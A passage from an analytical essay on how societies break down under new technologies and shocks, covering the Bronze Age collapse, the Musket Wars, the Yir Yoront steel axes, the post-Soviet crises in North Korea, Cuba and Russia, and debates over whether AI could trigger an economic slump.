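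There may also have been less destruction than Drews claimed. He wrote that almost every significant city or palace in the eastern Mediterranean was destroyed within 40 or 50 years. ACOUP's *Collections* (2026), from a history blog, gives a similar period, about 1220 to 1170 BC, but notes that many sites in the path of the supposed wave of destruction survived. Millek, in *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies* (2023), checked the excavation reports for 153 supposed destructions and rejected 94. Earlier scholars had misdated 33, assumed 35 on little evidence, and cited 26 that the excavators never reported. Among the twelve remaining sites in mainland Greece, he attributed the destruction of two or three to possible warfare and could find no cause for seven.

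In *1177 BC*, the archaeologist Eric Cline (2021) prefers to explain the Late Bronze Age collapse as a "perfect storm" of drought, famine, earthquakes, invasion, revolt and broken trade routes. The kingdoms depended on one another for goods such as copper and tin, the ingredients of bronze, so trouble in one could spread to the next. Cline thinks they could have survived any one of these shocks alone. A drought can cause a famine, and hungry people may rebel or raid their neighbours, so such shocks are more likely to strike together than if they were independent. Four independent shocks, each with a one in ten chance of striking in a given decade, would all strike in the same decade only once in 100,000 years on average.

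Cline's account fits the scattered dates and mixed causes better than a single military explanation does. It is also much harder to prove wrong, because almost any society that collapses has had several troubles in the preceding fifty years. New weapons may well have helped raiders sack some palaces, but there is little reason to think the kingdoms would have survived if the raiders had lacked them.

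### Muskets in New Zealand

The evidence for a technology's effects is much better in New Zealand, where people who lived through the Musket Wars could describe them. European traders brought muskets to the many independent Māori tribes, and the northern tribes got them first because ships called in the north. RNZ's *The Musket Wars* explains that the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika never became a Christian but encouraged missionaries to settle because he knew they would attract trade.

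The early muskets made little difference. Keane, in *Musket wars* (2012), describes them as old, of poor quality and very expensive. In 1807 or 1808 Ngāti Whātua, using traditional weapons, ambushed and defeated Ngāpuhi warriors who had guns. Muskets had more effect as warriors acquired more of them and gained practice. In 1821 Hongi Hika returned from Sydney with hundreds of muskets, and over the next two years he heavily defeated tribes in Auckland, Thames, Waikato and Rotorua.

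Every tribe then needed guns to defend itself, even if it preferred peace, because its neighbours might arm themselves. In 1820 a musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, so tribes had to reorganise their work around producing goods to sell. They also took captives in raids, who could grow more potatoes.

Keane estimates that the wars killed around 20,000 people, directly or indirectly, though nobody knows the actual number. NZHistory gives a total population of perhaps 100,000, so about a fifth of it may have died over some two decades. The First World War killed 18,000 New Zealanders out of more than a million, less than a tenth of that proportion.

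The wars faded in the 1830s, partly because most tribes had enough muskets by then. Muskets gave the greatest advantage against people who had none. Ngāi Tahu in the South Island, for instance, became much harder to defeat once they had their own. Māori engineers also redesigned their forts. They built a light outer fence to slow an attack, dug a trench behind the inner fence for the defenders to fire from, and hung bundles of green flax to absorb the shot.

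The potato, as well as the musket, contributed to the Musket Wars. Men had traditionally grown the kūmara, or sweet potato, because of the rituals it required, and they fought mainly in summer. Women and slaves could grow the newly introduced potato, which also gave more food per hectare, so more men could fight for longer and travel further. Some historians have suggested calling the conflicts the potato wars. Angela Ballara argued in *Taua* (2003) that the motives were mostly traditional, such as avenging earlier killings, and that muskets changed the scale of wars that Māori would have fought anyway. Custom could also limit the killing. In 1819 two branches of Ngāpuhi had access to muskets but fought each other with traditional weapons because they were close relatives.

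The musket wars killed many Māori but did not cause their society to collapse. Tribes lost land and moved, but they kept their leaders, farms and trade, and in the 1860s some fought long wars against British and colonial troops. Disease and the loss of land did more lasting damage. The Māori population fell from roughly 80,000 in 1840 to about 42,000 in 1896, mostly after the musket wars had ended.

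The Moriori of the Chatham Islands fared worse. In 1835 two Māori groups with guns reached the islands on a European ship. The Moriori, about 1,700 people, had a long-standing law against killing and decided not to fight. The invaders killed some and enslaved the rest, and by 1862 only 101 were left. Introduced diseases contributed to the deaths, and the invaders could probably have won without guns because the Moriori did not resist. But ships and muskets made the attack much easier, and the Moriori had no time to obtain either. This was a collapse on the four-step scale, and of the cases here it comes closest to one caused by new technology.

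### Steel axes among the Yir Yoront

A technology might also break a society without anyone using it as a weapon. The Yir Yoront lived by hunting, fishing and gathering on Australia's Cape York Peninsula. Lauriston Sharp, an American anthropologist who lived with them in the 1930s, argued in *Steel axes for stone-age Australians* (1952) that steel axes had undermined their trade, authority and beliefs.

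The stone for the old axes came through a chain of trading partners from quarries about 400 miles to the south. A Yir Yoront man gave about a dozen spears tipped with stingray barbs for one axe head. People 150 miles further south, who were closer to the quarries but not to the stingrays, gave only one spear. Much of this trade took place at large yearly gatherings, where people also held initiations and other ceremonies.

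Only men made and owned stone axes. Women used them most, mainly to cut firewood, but had to borrow them from a husband or another male relative, and younger men borrowed from older ones. Each loan reminded the borrower of the lender's authority. The axe also had a place in religion as a totem of one clan, with a myth explaining its origin.

Missionaries then gave steel axes to people they thought deserved them, including women and young men. Older men, who tended to distrust the mission, sometimes had to borrow an axe from a woman or a boy. Men no longer needed to get stone from southern partners, so the gatherings became less important. No myth explained the steel axe, which made people less sure of the other myths. The practical gain was modest, and Sharp observed that people spent most of the time they saved sleeping.

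This is a persuasive description of how a tool can hold up a social order, but it has serious gaps as an explanation of a collapse. One observer studied one group, decades after the first steel axes had arrived. In those decades the region's peoples had also faced killings by settlers, new diseases, cattle stations on their land and a Queensland law that let officials decide where Aboriginal people lived. The missionaries were also trying to change Yir Yoront beliefs directly. Nobody can separate the effect of the axe from these other pressures.

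A case from New Guinea suggests that the effect of new tools depends on who distributes them. In *From Stone to Steel* (1962), the anthropologist Richard Salisbury estimated, partly from people's memories, that steel axes cut the share of time Siane men spent on subsistence work from about 80% to 50%. He found no social breakdown. Steel first reached the Siane through their own trade routes, before Europeans did, so established leaders controlled it. Men used the extra time for ceremonies, politics and fighting.

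Sharp feared that Yir Yoront culture would disappear and that the people might die out. Their language is now endangered, but their descendants still live in the same region, mainly in the towns of Kowanyama and Pormpuraaw, and Australian courts have recognised native title there.

### Do states become more fragile with age?

Single cases are easy to dispute, so some researchers have studied many at once. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) used survival analysis, a method for studying how the risk of death changes with age. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), the data cover 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800 from a database called MOROS, and 291 societies from another called Seshat. In both databases, the risk that a state would end rose for about two centuries and then stayed high.

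To illustrate this pattern, suppose one group of states has a constant 0.5% risk of ending each year. In a second group, the annual risk rises evenly from zero to 1% over 200 years and then stays at 1%.

| Chance of ending | Steady risk | Rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| In the first 50 years | 22% | 6% |
| In the first 200 years | 63% | 63% |
| In the next 50 years, for a state that reaches 200 | 22% | 39% |

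Both groups lose the same share of states in 200 years, but where the risk rises with age, old states are much more vulnerable than young ones. A state aged 400 is in no more danger than one aged 200, so "shelf life" is not quite the right term.

An earlier study of 42 empires had found no effect of age. The new result uses far more cases, but the way researchers chose them may explain part of it. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) includes only states whose institutions did not depend on the charisma of one ruler. That rule tends to leave out states that fell apart when their founder died. Historians are also less likely to have records of a kingdom that lasted only ten years. Both gaps would make young states look safer than they were.

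A larger problem is that Kemp counts changes of dynasty, and even Rome's change from republic to empire, as "ends" along with complete breakdowns, though most people's daily lives went on as before. The database also leaves out the Maya, whose abandoned cities are among the most famous examples of collapse, because it is unclear whether they qualified as a state or when they began and ended. So the study is weak evidence about collapse, though it is fair evidence that ruling systems wear out.

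Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions could all reduce resilience over time, though their survival analysis does not test these causes. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and catastrophes are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on conditions inside the society. The Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest may be an example. They had crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and took longer to recover each time.

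### Do frequent setbacks help?

Other evidence suggests the opposite, that trouble makes a population stronger. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) studied 154 downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. They roughly estimated population from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period, since more people usually leave more remains.

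For each downturn they calculated a resistance score, based on how far the population fell, and a resilience score, based on how much of the loss it had regained by the end. A population that fell from 100 to 80 and returned to 95 would score 0.67 for resistance and 0.6 for resilience. The median resilience was 0.64, which means regaining nearly four-fifths of the loss. The median downturn lasted 98 years.

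Populations with more frequent downturns scored higher on both resistance and resilience. Frequency accounted for 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% in resilience, which are large effects for data of this kind. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups, and perhaps more practice at surviving them. Riris and colleagues speculate that people learned about their land during hard times and strengthened the networks through which they shared knowledge. Zimmer (2024) notes that ecologists have found a similar pattern in forests, and Holling's budworm is one example.

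However, some of the relationship could come from how the researchers calculated frequency. They divided each downturn's place in its region's sequence by the downturn's length, so a region's fourth downturn scores 80 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years but only 20 if it lasted 200. Short downturns therefore count as frequent, and they may also be shallower because the population had less time to fall.

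There is also a survivor effect, since a population that died out in its first downturn had no later one in which to show what it had learned. The causes of 65 of the 154 downturns are unclear. The finding still fits Manheim's argument that small failures teach people to prepare, but it would be more convincing if a simple count of earlier downturns gave the same result.

### Collapse or reorganisation?

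Luke Kemp, who built the MOROS database and worked on the ageing study, blames collapse on out-of-control oligarchy in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), according to Publishers Weekly's review. In his account, elites take more and more from everyone else, compete among themselves and weaken the state until a drought or an invasion brings it down. Kemp puts the average lifespan of states at 326 years and that of the largest at only 155, according to Kirkus Reviews, and concludes that large states can be surprisingly fragile.

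Inequality alone does not explain much about when states fall. Nearly all the states in the database had powerful elites, including those that lasted for many centuries. Supporting the theory therefore requires evidence that inequality rose before states fell and rose less in similar states that survived, which is scarce for most ancient societies. Kemp's explanation also leaves little room for technology as an independent cause, though new weapons or crops can help an elite take more.

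Many archaeologists object to the word "collapse". *Questioning Collapse* (2010), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, is largely a reply to Jared Diamond's popular book *Collapse* (2005). It argues that people usually reorganised, moved or dropped an expensive government, and that stories of self-destruction can hide what colonisers did. On Rapa Nui (Easter Island), which Diamond presented as a society that ruined itself by cutting down its trees, a 2024 study of ancient DNA found no sign of a population crash before Europeans arrived. Peruvian slave raids in the 1860s and the epidemics that followed are well documented, and only about 110 islanders remained by 1877.

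In *Resilience and Rebirth*, Cline (2024) examined eight societies after the Bronze Age and found that the Assyrians and Babylonians coped, while the Cypriots and Phoenicians transformed themselves. But he argues that the Hittites and Mycenaeans did collapse, and that speaking only of "transformation" can play down how much people suffered.

| Society | What ended | What continued |
|---|---|---|
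| Mycenaean Greece | Palaces, and writing for about four centuries | Villages, the Greek language, the names of many gods |
| Hittite empire | The empire and its capital | Smaller Neo-Hittite states |
| Phoenician cities | The great powers that had dominated them | Trade, which later expanded across the Mediterranean |
| Southern Maya cities | Royal dynasties and most of the urban population | Cities further north, and Maya languages that millions of people speak today |

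Much of the dispute is about what has to end for a society to count as collapsed. Kemp mostly counts states, while McAnany and Yoffee are mostly concerned with peoples and cultures, so they can agree on the facts of a case and still describe it differently. Their views are also closer than they seem, because Kemp thinks ordinary people were often better off after an oppressive state fell.

Somalia, one of Kemp's examples, shows how much that judgement depends on which years are compared. The economist Peter Leeson found in 2007 that 14 of 18 measures of welfare had improved since the last years of the dictatorship that fell in 1991. But the later averages do not include the more than 200,000 people killed by famine and war soon after it fell.

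### What differs in an industrial society

A farmer in Mycenaean Greece could grow barley whether or not the palace was standing. In the United States, fewer than 2% of workers farm, and they depend on diesel, spare parts and bank loans. About half the world's people eat food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser made in factories. Tainter describes collapse as a way for people to save money by giving up an expensive state, which assumes that they can still feed themselves afterwards. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be much worse than the ancient ones for this reason, and because governments now have nuclear weapons.

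Other differences are more reassuring. Māori and the Yir Yoront received new tools from the same outsiders who brought new diseases and took their land. A country that adopts its own inventions does not face that combination. Industrial societies also keep copies of their records in many places and have neighbours who can send food and engineers, as Ukraine's neighbours have done. Elections let people replace their rulers without ending the state, whereas many of the "ends" in the MOROS database are changes of dynasty. Scheffer warns in a University of Exeter press release that modern societies are not immune to the old mechanisms. However, the evidence for the ageing pattern comes entirely from states that existed before 1800, and the pattern may not apply to democracies.

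The dangers of unequal access apply more directly to AI. Muskets did the most harm in the years when some Māori tribes had many and others had none, and the harm fell once the others caught up and rebuilt their forts. Software is in a similar period now if attackers can use AI to find flaws before small hospitals and town councils can fix them. Māori defenders needed about fifteen years to catch up and build a defence, but there may be no defence against some weapons, such as the home-made nuclear bomb that Bostrom imagined.

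Authority that depends on scarcity is also vulnerable in any society. Older Yir Yoront men had influence partly because others had to ask them for an axe, much as doctors, lawyers and senior engineers have some of theirs because people need their advice. Cheap AI advice could reduce that influence without reducing the food supply, and most people might welcome it. The loss of influence would become dangerous if the same experts were the ones who knew how to run things when the software failed.

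## North Korea, Cuba and Russia after the Soviet collapse

Few industrial societies have suddenly lost the supplies or institutions they depended on, but North Korea, Cuba and Russia did when the Soviet Union fell apart. North Korea and Cuba had relied on cheap Soviet oil. Russia had plenty of oil, but lost the planning system that set what its factories made and whom they supplied. Output fell by a third or more in all three countries. North Korea had a famine, Cuba avoided one, and large numbers of Russian men died early although the country had enough food.

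These cases are evidence of how severe a breakdown can be, how long it can last, and what stops it, although no new technology caused any of them.

### From lost oil to lost harvests in North Korea

North Korea promoted self-reliance, but it had no oil of its own, and its farms used unusually large amounts of fertiliser and pumped water. Haggard and Noland (2007), in *Famine in North Korea*, report that in 1990 the Soviet Union began to demand that North Korea pay world prices in foreign currency. By 1993 imports from Russia had fallen to a tenth of their late-1980s level. China replaced some of the lost imports, then also asked for cash and cut its maize exports.

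*Fuel and Famine* (Williams, Von Hippel and Hayes, 2000) reports that by 1996 North Korea's oil imports were about 40% of their 1990 level, and electricity generation had fallen from 46 billion to 24 billion kilowatt-hours. Coal output also halved despite the country's large reserves, because the mines lacked spare parts and some had flooded. Factories without coal could not make the parts and steel that the railways needed, and the railways then could not deliver coal to the factories.

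Farms lost three things at once:

- Fertiliser: They needed about 700,000 tons of nutrients a year. Making that much takes up to 2 million tons of coal, plus trains to carry the coal and the finished product. After 1995 the country made less than 100,000 tons a year.
- Diesel: The national supply fell from 750,000 tons a year to about 300,000. The army kept 160,000, which left 140,000 for everyone else, and the farms alone needed that much. They got about 30,000, so most tractors stood idle.
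- Water: More than half of the pumping for irrigation takes place in May, when the pumps need over a third of the power the grid can deliver. Three major pumping stations averaged nearly 600 power failures a year.

North Korea's official figures show the grain harvest holding up until the floods of 1995 and then collapsing. Haggard and Noland distrust these figures because the government wanted to look strong during its nuclear dispute with the United States and needy once it was asking for aid. US estimates show the harvest falling by about a third before the floods, from 5.1 million tons in 1990 to 3.4 million in 1994.

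### How the ration system failed

The state ration system fed 60% to 70% of North Koreans, including almost everyone in the cities. As grain ran short, the government pressed farmers for more. After the 1995 harvest, it cut the grain that farm families could keep from 167 kilograms a person to 107, which was too little to live on. Farmers responded by harvesting early and hiding food. UN assessors estimated losses from the 1996 floods at about 300,000 tons, but more than a million tons of maize also disappeared, and hungry farmers had probably eaten or hidden much of it. This left less for the cities. Refugees reported average rations of 150 grams a day in 1994 and 30 grams in 1997. An adult needs more than 350 grams a day, even with other food. Most of the refugees came from the worst-hit areas, so the national average was probably higher.

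The industrial cities of the north-east suffered most, because their factories had closed and their people had no land. Natsios (1999) argues in *The Politics of Famine in North Korea* that the government deliberately cut off the region starting in 1994. Haggard and Noland consider much of the evidence circumstantial, since a broken transport system would have had a similar effect. But they point out that the government did not let aid ships deliver directly to the north-east until 1997.

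They find that North Korea probably had enough food throughout the 1990s to keep everyone alive, if the government had shared it equally. The harvest figures are too uncertain to prove this, but modest extra imports would have covered any shortfall. Instead, the government bought less food abroad as aid arrived, and in 1999 it bought 40 fighter jets from Kazakhstan.

Vietnam also lost its Soviet trade, but it opened up to foreign investors and nearly tripled its exports between 1990 and 1995, while North Korea's exports fell by more than half. Government policy therefore explains much of the starvation that followed when the energy shortage reduced North Korea's harvests.

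### Counting the dead

Nobody knows how many North Koreans died in the famine. The government statistician Kim, in *The Demographic Impacts of Prolonged Famine in North Korea*, and the demographers Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek estimated the toll from the country's 1993 and 2008 censuses. Good Friends, a South Korean Buddhist charity, based its estimate on interviews with refugees in China.

| Source | Famine deaths | Period |
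|---|---|---|
| North Korean officials | 220,000 | 1995–98 |
| Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek | 240,000 to 420,000 | 1990s |
| Kim | 482,000 | 1994–2005 |
| Haggard and Noland | 600,000 to 1 million | Early 1990s to 1998 |
| Natsios | 2 to 3 million | 1994–98 |
| Good Friends | 2.8 to 3.5 million | 1995–98 |

The highest estimates mostly assume that the whole country suffered as badly as the refugees' home towns. A team from Johns Hopkins University, for example, estimated from interviews that nearly 12% of the people in one north-eastern province had died. Applying that rate to all 22 million North Koreans gives 2.6 million deaths. Haggard and Noland reply that about 4 million people, mainly soldiers and residents of the capital, had some protection. Applying the rate to the other 18 million gives just over 2 million deaths, and even that figure is right only if every province was hit as badly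 as one of the worst.

The lower estimates depend on what the researchers count as normal mortality. Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek get 600,000 to 850,000 deaths if they include those from the general decline in living conditions up to 2008. The censuses also have gaps. Kim found that the 1993 census's age tables left out about 690,000 people, nearly all of them men and probably mostly soldiers. The most credible toll is between about 250,000 and one million deaths, or roughly 1% to 5% of the population.

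### Why Cuba had hunger without mass famine

Cuba's shock was at least as large. *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances* reports that Cuba's foreign trade fell by 80%, and that the country had imported about half of its food. *Cuban epidemic neuropathy* reports that by 1992 output was about 35% below its 1989 level. The government called these years the "special period in time of peace".

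Cuba's food supply fell from about 2,900 calories per person a day to under 1,900. Franco, Bilal and colleagues report in *Population-wide weight loss and regain in relation to diabetes burden* that Cubans lost an average of about 5.5 kilograms. More than 50,000 people developed a disease that damaged their eyesight or nerves, probably in large part because they lacked B vitamins. Tuberculosis also increased. But people also walked and cycled more, and *Energy Balance and Risk of Mortality in Spanish Older Adults* cites a study that found diabetes deaths fell by half and heart disease deaths by 20% to 35%.

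Rationing did much to prevent famine. Every household had a ration book, and young children and pregnant women got extra. If everyone gets 1,860 calories a day, everyone is hungry but most people survive. But if a privileged fifth keeps eating 2,900, the rest average only 1,600, and the poorest of them get far less.

Cubans also found substitutes. Farmers replaced tractors with oxen, commuters rode bicycles imported from China, and city residents planted vegetables on empty land. In 1993 the government turned most of the big state farms into cooperatives, and a year later it let farmers sell their surplus at market prices. The climate helped too, because Cubans can grow food all year and do not need to heat their homes. Cuba still imported much of its grain, however, and enthusiasts sometimes exaggerate what the city gardens achieved.

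Cuba also relied heavily on money from abroad. The government built up tourism, and in 1993 it legalised the use of dollars, which let families openly spend what relatives in the United States sent them. Legalising dollars increased inequality, because many Cubans had no relatives abroad.

Economists disagree about how much the reforms achieved. Hernández-Catá (2001), in *The Fall and Recovery of the Cuban Economy in the 1990's*, credits the recovery of 1994 to 1996 to stabilisation and freer markets, but doubts that it would last without more of both. *Is Cuba's Economic Reform Process Paralyzed* says the reforms largely stopped in early 1996. The economy did not fully recover until after 2000, when Venezuela began to supply cheap oil.

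Cuba's infant mortality kept falling throughout the special period, which suggests that the health service still reached most families. But Escobedo, de Armas and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of economic sanctions on child health in Cuba*, report that infant mortality has risen from 4.0 to 9.9 per 1,000 births over the past decade.

### Russia's lost output and early deaths

Russia's output fell by about 40% between 1990 and 1998 and did not return to its 1990 level until about 2007. The official figures probably exaggerate the fall, because they omit much of the informal economy and because some Soviet output had been of little use. Electricity generation fell by only about a quarter.

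The economists Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer argued in 1997 that much of the fall in output came from broken supply chains. Under central planning, factories had to deliver to the customers named in the plan. Once they could sell to anyone, a single supplier leaving for a better offer could stop a whole production line. As in Manheim's system of many parts, the risk grows with the number of suppliers. A product that needs ten, each with a 90% chance of delivering, gets made only about 35% of the time. Blanchard and Kremer found that output fell most in industries with the most complicated inputs. New suppliers and contracts take years to develop, so a country can keep its factories, workers and fuel and still produce far less.

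Russians mostly had enough to eat, partly because millions of families grew potatoes on small plots. But life expectancy for men fell to 57.4 years in 1994, the lowest ever recorded in Russia, according to *Recent Mortality Trend Reversal in Russia*. *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region* reports that the rate of early death among men rose by more than two-thirds in four years.

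*The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* cites an estimate of 4 million extra deaths in Russia between 1990 and 1995. That seems high. Counting only deaths above the 1990 level gives a little under 2 million, or about 1.3% of the population, which is still similar to the share of North Koreans who died in the famine according to the lowest estimates.

Most researchers think alcohol was the main direct cause of Russia's extra deaths. According to *Preventable mortality in the Russian Federation*, most of these deaths were among working-age men with little education, and poor health care also contributed. An anti-alcohol campaign between 1985 and 1988 had quickly raised life expectancy, but when it ended, vodka became cheap and easy to get. Some of those who died in the early 1990s were therefore heavy drinkers who would have died sooner without the campaign.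 In 2013 Jay Bhattacharya and two other economists argued that the end of the campaign explains a large share of the extra deaths.

That is probably not the whole explanation. The Baltic states had gone through the same campaign, but their life expectancy recovered quickly in the late 1990s, while Russia's fell again after the 1998 financial crisis. *The burden of disease in Russia from 1980 to 2016* treats this as evidence that stress from economic and political upheaval led people to drink more.

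Others blame rapid privatisation for putting people out of work. Soviet firms had kept far more workers than they needed, which was wasteful but gave people some security. A comparison of countries found higher death rates among working-age men where governments had privatised very quickly. The Czech Republic is an exception, because it also privatised quickly but its death rates fell steadily through the 1990s, as *Between 'Pioneers' of the Cardiovascular Revolution and Its 'Late Followers'* shows. Losing a job was probably more dangerous where vodka was cheap and the state offered little help.

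Male life expectancy in Russia did not return to its late-1980s level until the early 2010s, several years after economic output had recovered. Tighter rules on alcohol from 2006 probably helped.

### What made the difference

| | North Korea | Cuba | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main loss | Cheap oil, spare parts and food imports | Cheap oil and four-fifths of foreign trade | Central planning and links between suppliers |
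| Fall in output | 46% (1990–98) | About 35% | About 40% |
| Substitutes | Mostly hand labour and firewood | Oxen, bicycles, gardens, new kinds of farm | Household plots and barter |
| Sharing of what remained | By rank and region | Basic rations for everyone | Very unequal, with many wages unpaid for months |
| Trade and aid | Late and restricted | Tourism and remittances, despite the US embargo | Oil and gas exports, foreign loans |
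| State capacity | Strong control, poor information | Strong, with services that reached most people | Weak |

North Korea did much worse than Cuba, and the size of the shock does not explain the difference. Friedrichs, in *Peak Oil Futures*, uses the two to show how differently countries can respond to a sudden loss of oil. Cuba shared its food more evenly and let people look for substitutes, while North Korea punished people for travelling in search of food.

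A powerful state did not prevent famine in North Korea. The government could move whole families to remote provinces, but local officials were so afraid of admitting failure that they borrowed grain from one another to show to inspectors. Russia's government was much weaker, but Russians could trade, travel and complain. A comparison of only three countries, with such different climates, cannot establish how much each factor mattered.

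All three cases count as breakdowns on the four-step scale. Cuba is the mildest, since its output fell far enough to qualify but its health service and public order largely held. In Russia, the Soviet state disappeared, but a new government took over at once and most essential services continued.

Of the three countries, North Korea came closest to collapse. Kim estimates that male life expectancy fell from 67.0 years in 1993 to 59.5 in 1998, and had recovered only to 64.1 by 2008. By South Korean estimates, the North generated less electricity in 2019 than in 1990. The damage has lasted long enough to count as a collapse, but the government and army kept working, and markets replaced part of the ration system.

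All three countries could also draw on money or aid from countries whose economies still worked. Russia earned far more from its oil when prices rose after 1999, and Cuba received money from tourists and emigrants and later support from Venezuela. North Korea received more than $2.3 billion in aid between 1995 and 2005, not counting China's, although large shipments did not begin until about a year after it appealed for aid in August 1995. Importers that lost gas in 2022 or oil in 2026 could likewise buy replacements because other countries still had some to sell.

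A shock that hit every country at once would remove most of this help. In 2000 North Korean farms used about 210,000 tons of fertiliser nutrients, but the country's own factories had made only 28,300 tons of that. The rest came from abroad, much of it as aid, and other countries could not have sent it if their own fertiliser plants had stopped.

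## AI as a shock to jobs, spending and tax revenue

North Korea, Cuba and Russia became poorer because they could no longer make or import enough. AI might instead cause a slump by making many things cheap to produce while taking away the wages that people spend. In February 2026 a small investment research firm published a detailed story about such a slump, and share prices fell the next day.

### The Citrini scenario

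Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", takes the form of a memo from June 2028 looking back on an economic crisis. Its authors call it a scenario, not a prediction. The chain of events has five links:

| Link | Example from the scenario |
|---|---|
| AI replaces office workers | A product manager on $180,000 loses her job and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000 |
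| Spending falls | The United States is in recession by the second quarter of 2027 |
| Firms cut costs with more AI | A firm that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million |
| Loans fail | Software companies default from mid-2027, and investors begin to doubt $13 trillion of mortgages |
| Tax revenue drops as benefit claims rise | Federal revenue is 12% below forecast |

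In one scenario, US unemployment reaches 10.2% by June 2028 and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its peak. Layoffs continue in a loop "with no natural brake", because AI keeps improving and the savings from each round of layoffs pay for the next.

Citrini's scenario came out on a Sunday, and the Dow Jones index fell 1.7% the next day, according to Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026). *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that IBM fell 13%, its worst day since 2000. The scenario was not the only cause, as investors were also worried about tariffs. In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economist Noah Smith links IBM's fall to an announcement that Anthropic's AI could handle COBOL, an old programming language. Smith also complains that Citrini used no explicit model, so readers cannot see what it assumes about the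 economy.

### When the loop dies out and when it grows

A small model can fill that gap. Suppose AI replaces workers who earned $100 in total, and that workers stop spending 90% of any income they lose. Three other numbers matter:

- *b* is the share of the lost wages that benefits or new jobs replace.
- *p* is the share of the saved wages that firms, their owners and AI suppliers spend.
- *h* is the amount that firms cut from wages for each dollar of sales they lose.

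The first round of layoffs lowers total spending by $100 × (0.9 × (1 − *b*) − *p*). Firms respond to their lost sales by cutting more wages, so each dollar of lost spending leads to the loss of R more dollars, where

R = *h* × (0.9 × (1 − *b*) − *p*)

This is the branching number again, measured in dollars. As before, the total is the first fall divided by (1 − R).

| Wages cut per $1 of lost sales (*h*) | Lost wages replaced (*b*) | Saved wages spent (*p*) | R | Total fall in spending |
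|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | 30% | 50% | 0.08 | $14 |
| $0.60 | 30% | 20% | 0.26 | $58 |
| $0.60 | 0% | 0% | 0.54 | $196 |
| $1.00 | 0% | 0% | 0.90 | $900 |
| $1.20 | 0% | 0% | 1.08 | Grows without limit |
| $1.20 | 30% | 20% | 0.52 | $89 |

With no benefits and no spending from profits, the loop grows only if firms cut more than $1.11 of wages for every dollar of sales they lose. Firms might do that for a while if weak sales pushed them to buy AI they had been putting off, but the loop would stop because they would eventually run out of jobs that AI can do. Modest benefits and some spending from profits bring R well below 1.

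In Citrini's example, a firm cuts $30 million from wages and spends $15 million more on AI. If AI suppliers spend that money on buildings, power and staff, *p* is about 50%, and the example belongs in the first row of the table. Some of the money would go abroad, for instance to chip factories in Taiwan, which would make the American slump worse. Even so, Citrini seems to underestimate how much the AI industry would spend.

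The bank Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). US wages total roughly $13 trillion a year, so one in 11 workers on average pay earn about $1.2 trillion. If they all lost their jobs in one year, the second row of the table implies that spending would fall by about $700 billion, or 2% of US output. The speed of the layoffs matters at least as much as the loop, because the same loss spread over ten years would be about 0.2% of output a year, which ordinary growth would more than offset.

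### Why firms might automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why firms might lay off workers even if layoffs hurt sales. In its model, each displaced worker costs an industry λ(1 − η)*w* in sales, where *w* is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost income that other sources replace.

In one illustration, the AI costs 30% as much as the worker, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and 30% of lost income is replaced. Replacing a worker who earns $100 then saves the firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that automates loses only $3.50 of those sales. Each firm therefore automates more than it would if the firms decided together, and about twice as much if there are very many firms.

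This is Manheim's argument about resilience as a public good, applied to customers' incomes instead of backups. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a tax on automation would correct the problem, while a universal basic income would support people without changing firms' incentive to automate. However, their basic model exaggerates the loss by assuming that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. It also shows only that firms have a reason to automate too much, which does not mean the economy must collapse.

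### Can an economy produce more and sell less?

The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) made the best-known reply to Citrini. National accounts count unsold goods as spending by the firm that holds them, so measured output cannot rise while total spending falls. If workers buy less while output rises, somebody else must be buying more. Citadel argues that a lasting slump would require much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, almost no new investment, no government response and no limit on computing power, all at the same time.

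Citadel's accounting is correct, but it doesn't show that output will rise. AI could raise the amount an economy can produce while weak demand leaves machines idle. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, give an example in which AI raises potential output by 10% and capital owners' share of income from 40% to 43%. In their model, if the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) fixed, the owners' total income stays the same. Since 43% of the new output has to equal 40% of the old, output falls by 7%. If the central bank instead sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, output eventually rises by 10%.

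In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas considers a more extreme case, in which workers spend 90% of extra income, owners spend 20%, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%. Output falls by 48%, because more income goes to owners, who spend little of it since they already have most of what they want. Investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to make up for the lost spending.

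The result depends heavily on how much more people buy when prices fall. In Imas's example, the part of spending that doesn't depend on income rises only from 38 to 40. If it rose to 57 instead, output would shrink only if labour's share fell below about 33%. Imas thinks an actual fall in output is unlikely, partly because people keep finding new things to want. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht similarly objects that Citrini leaves out what happens to demand when intelligence becomes much cheaper.

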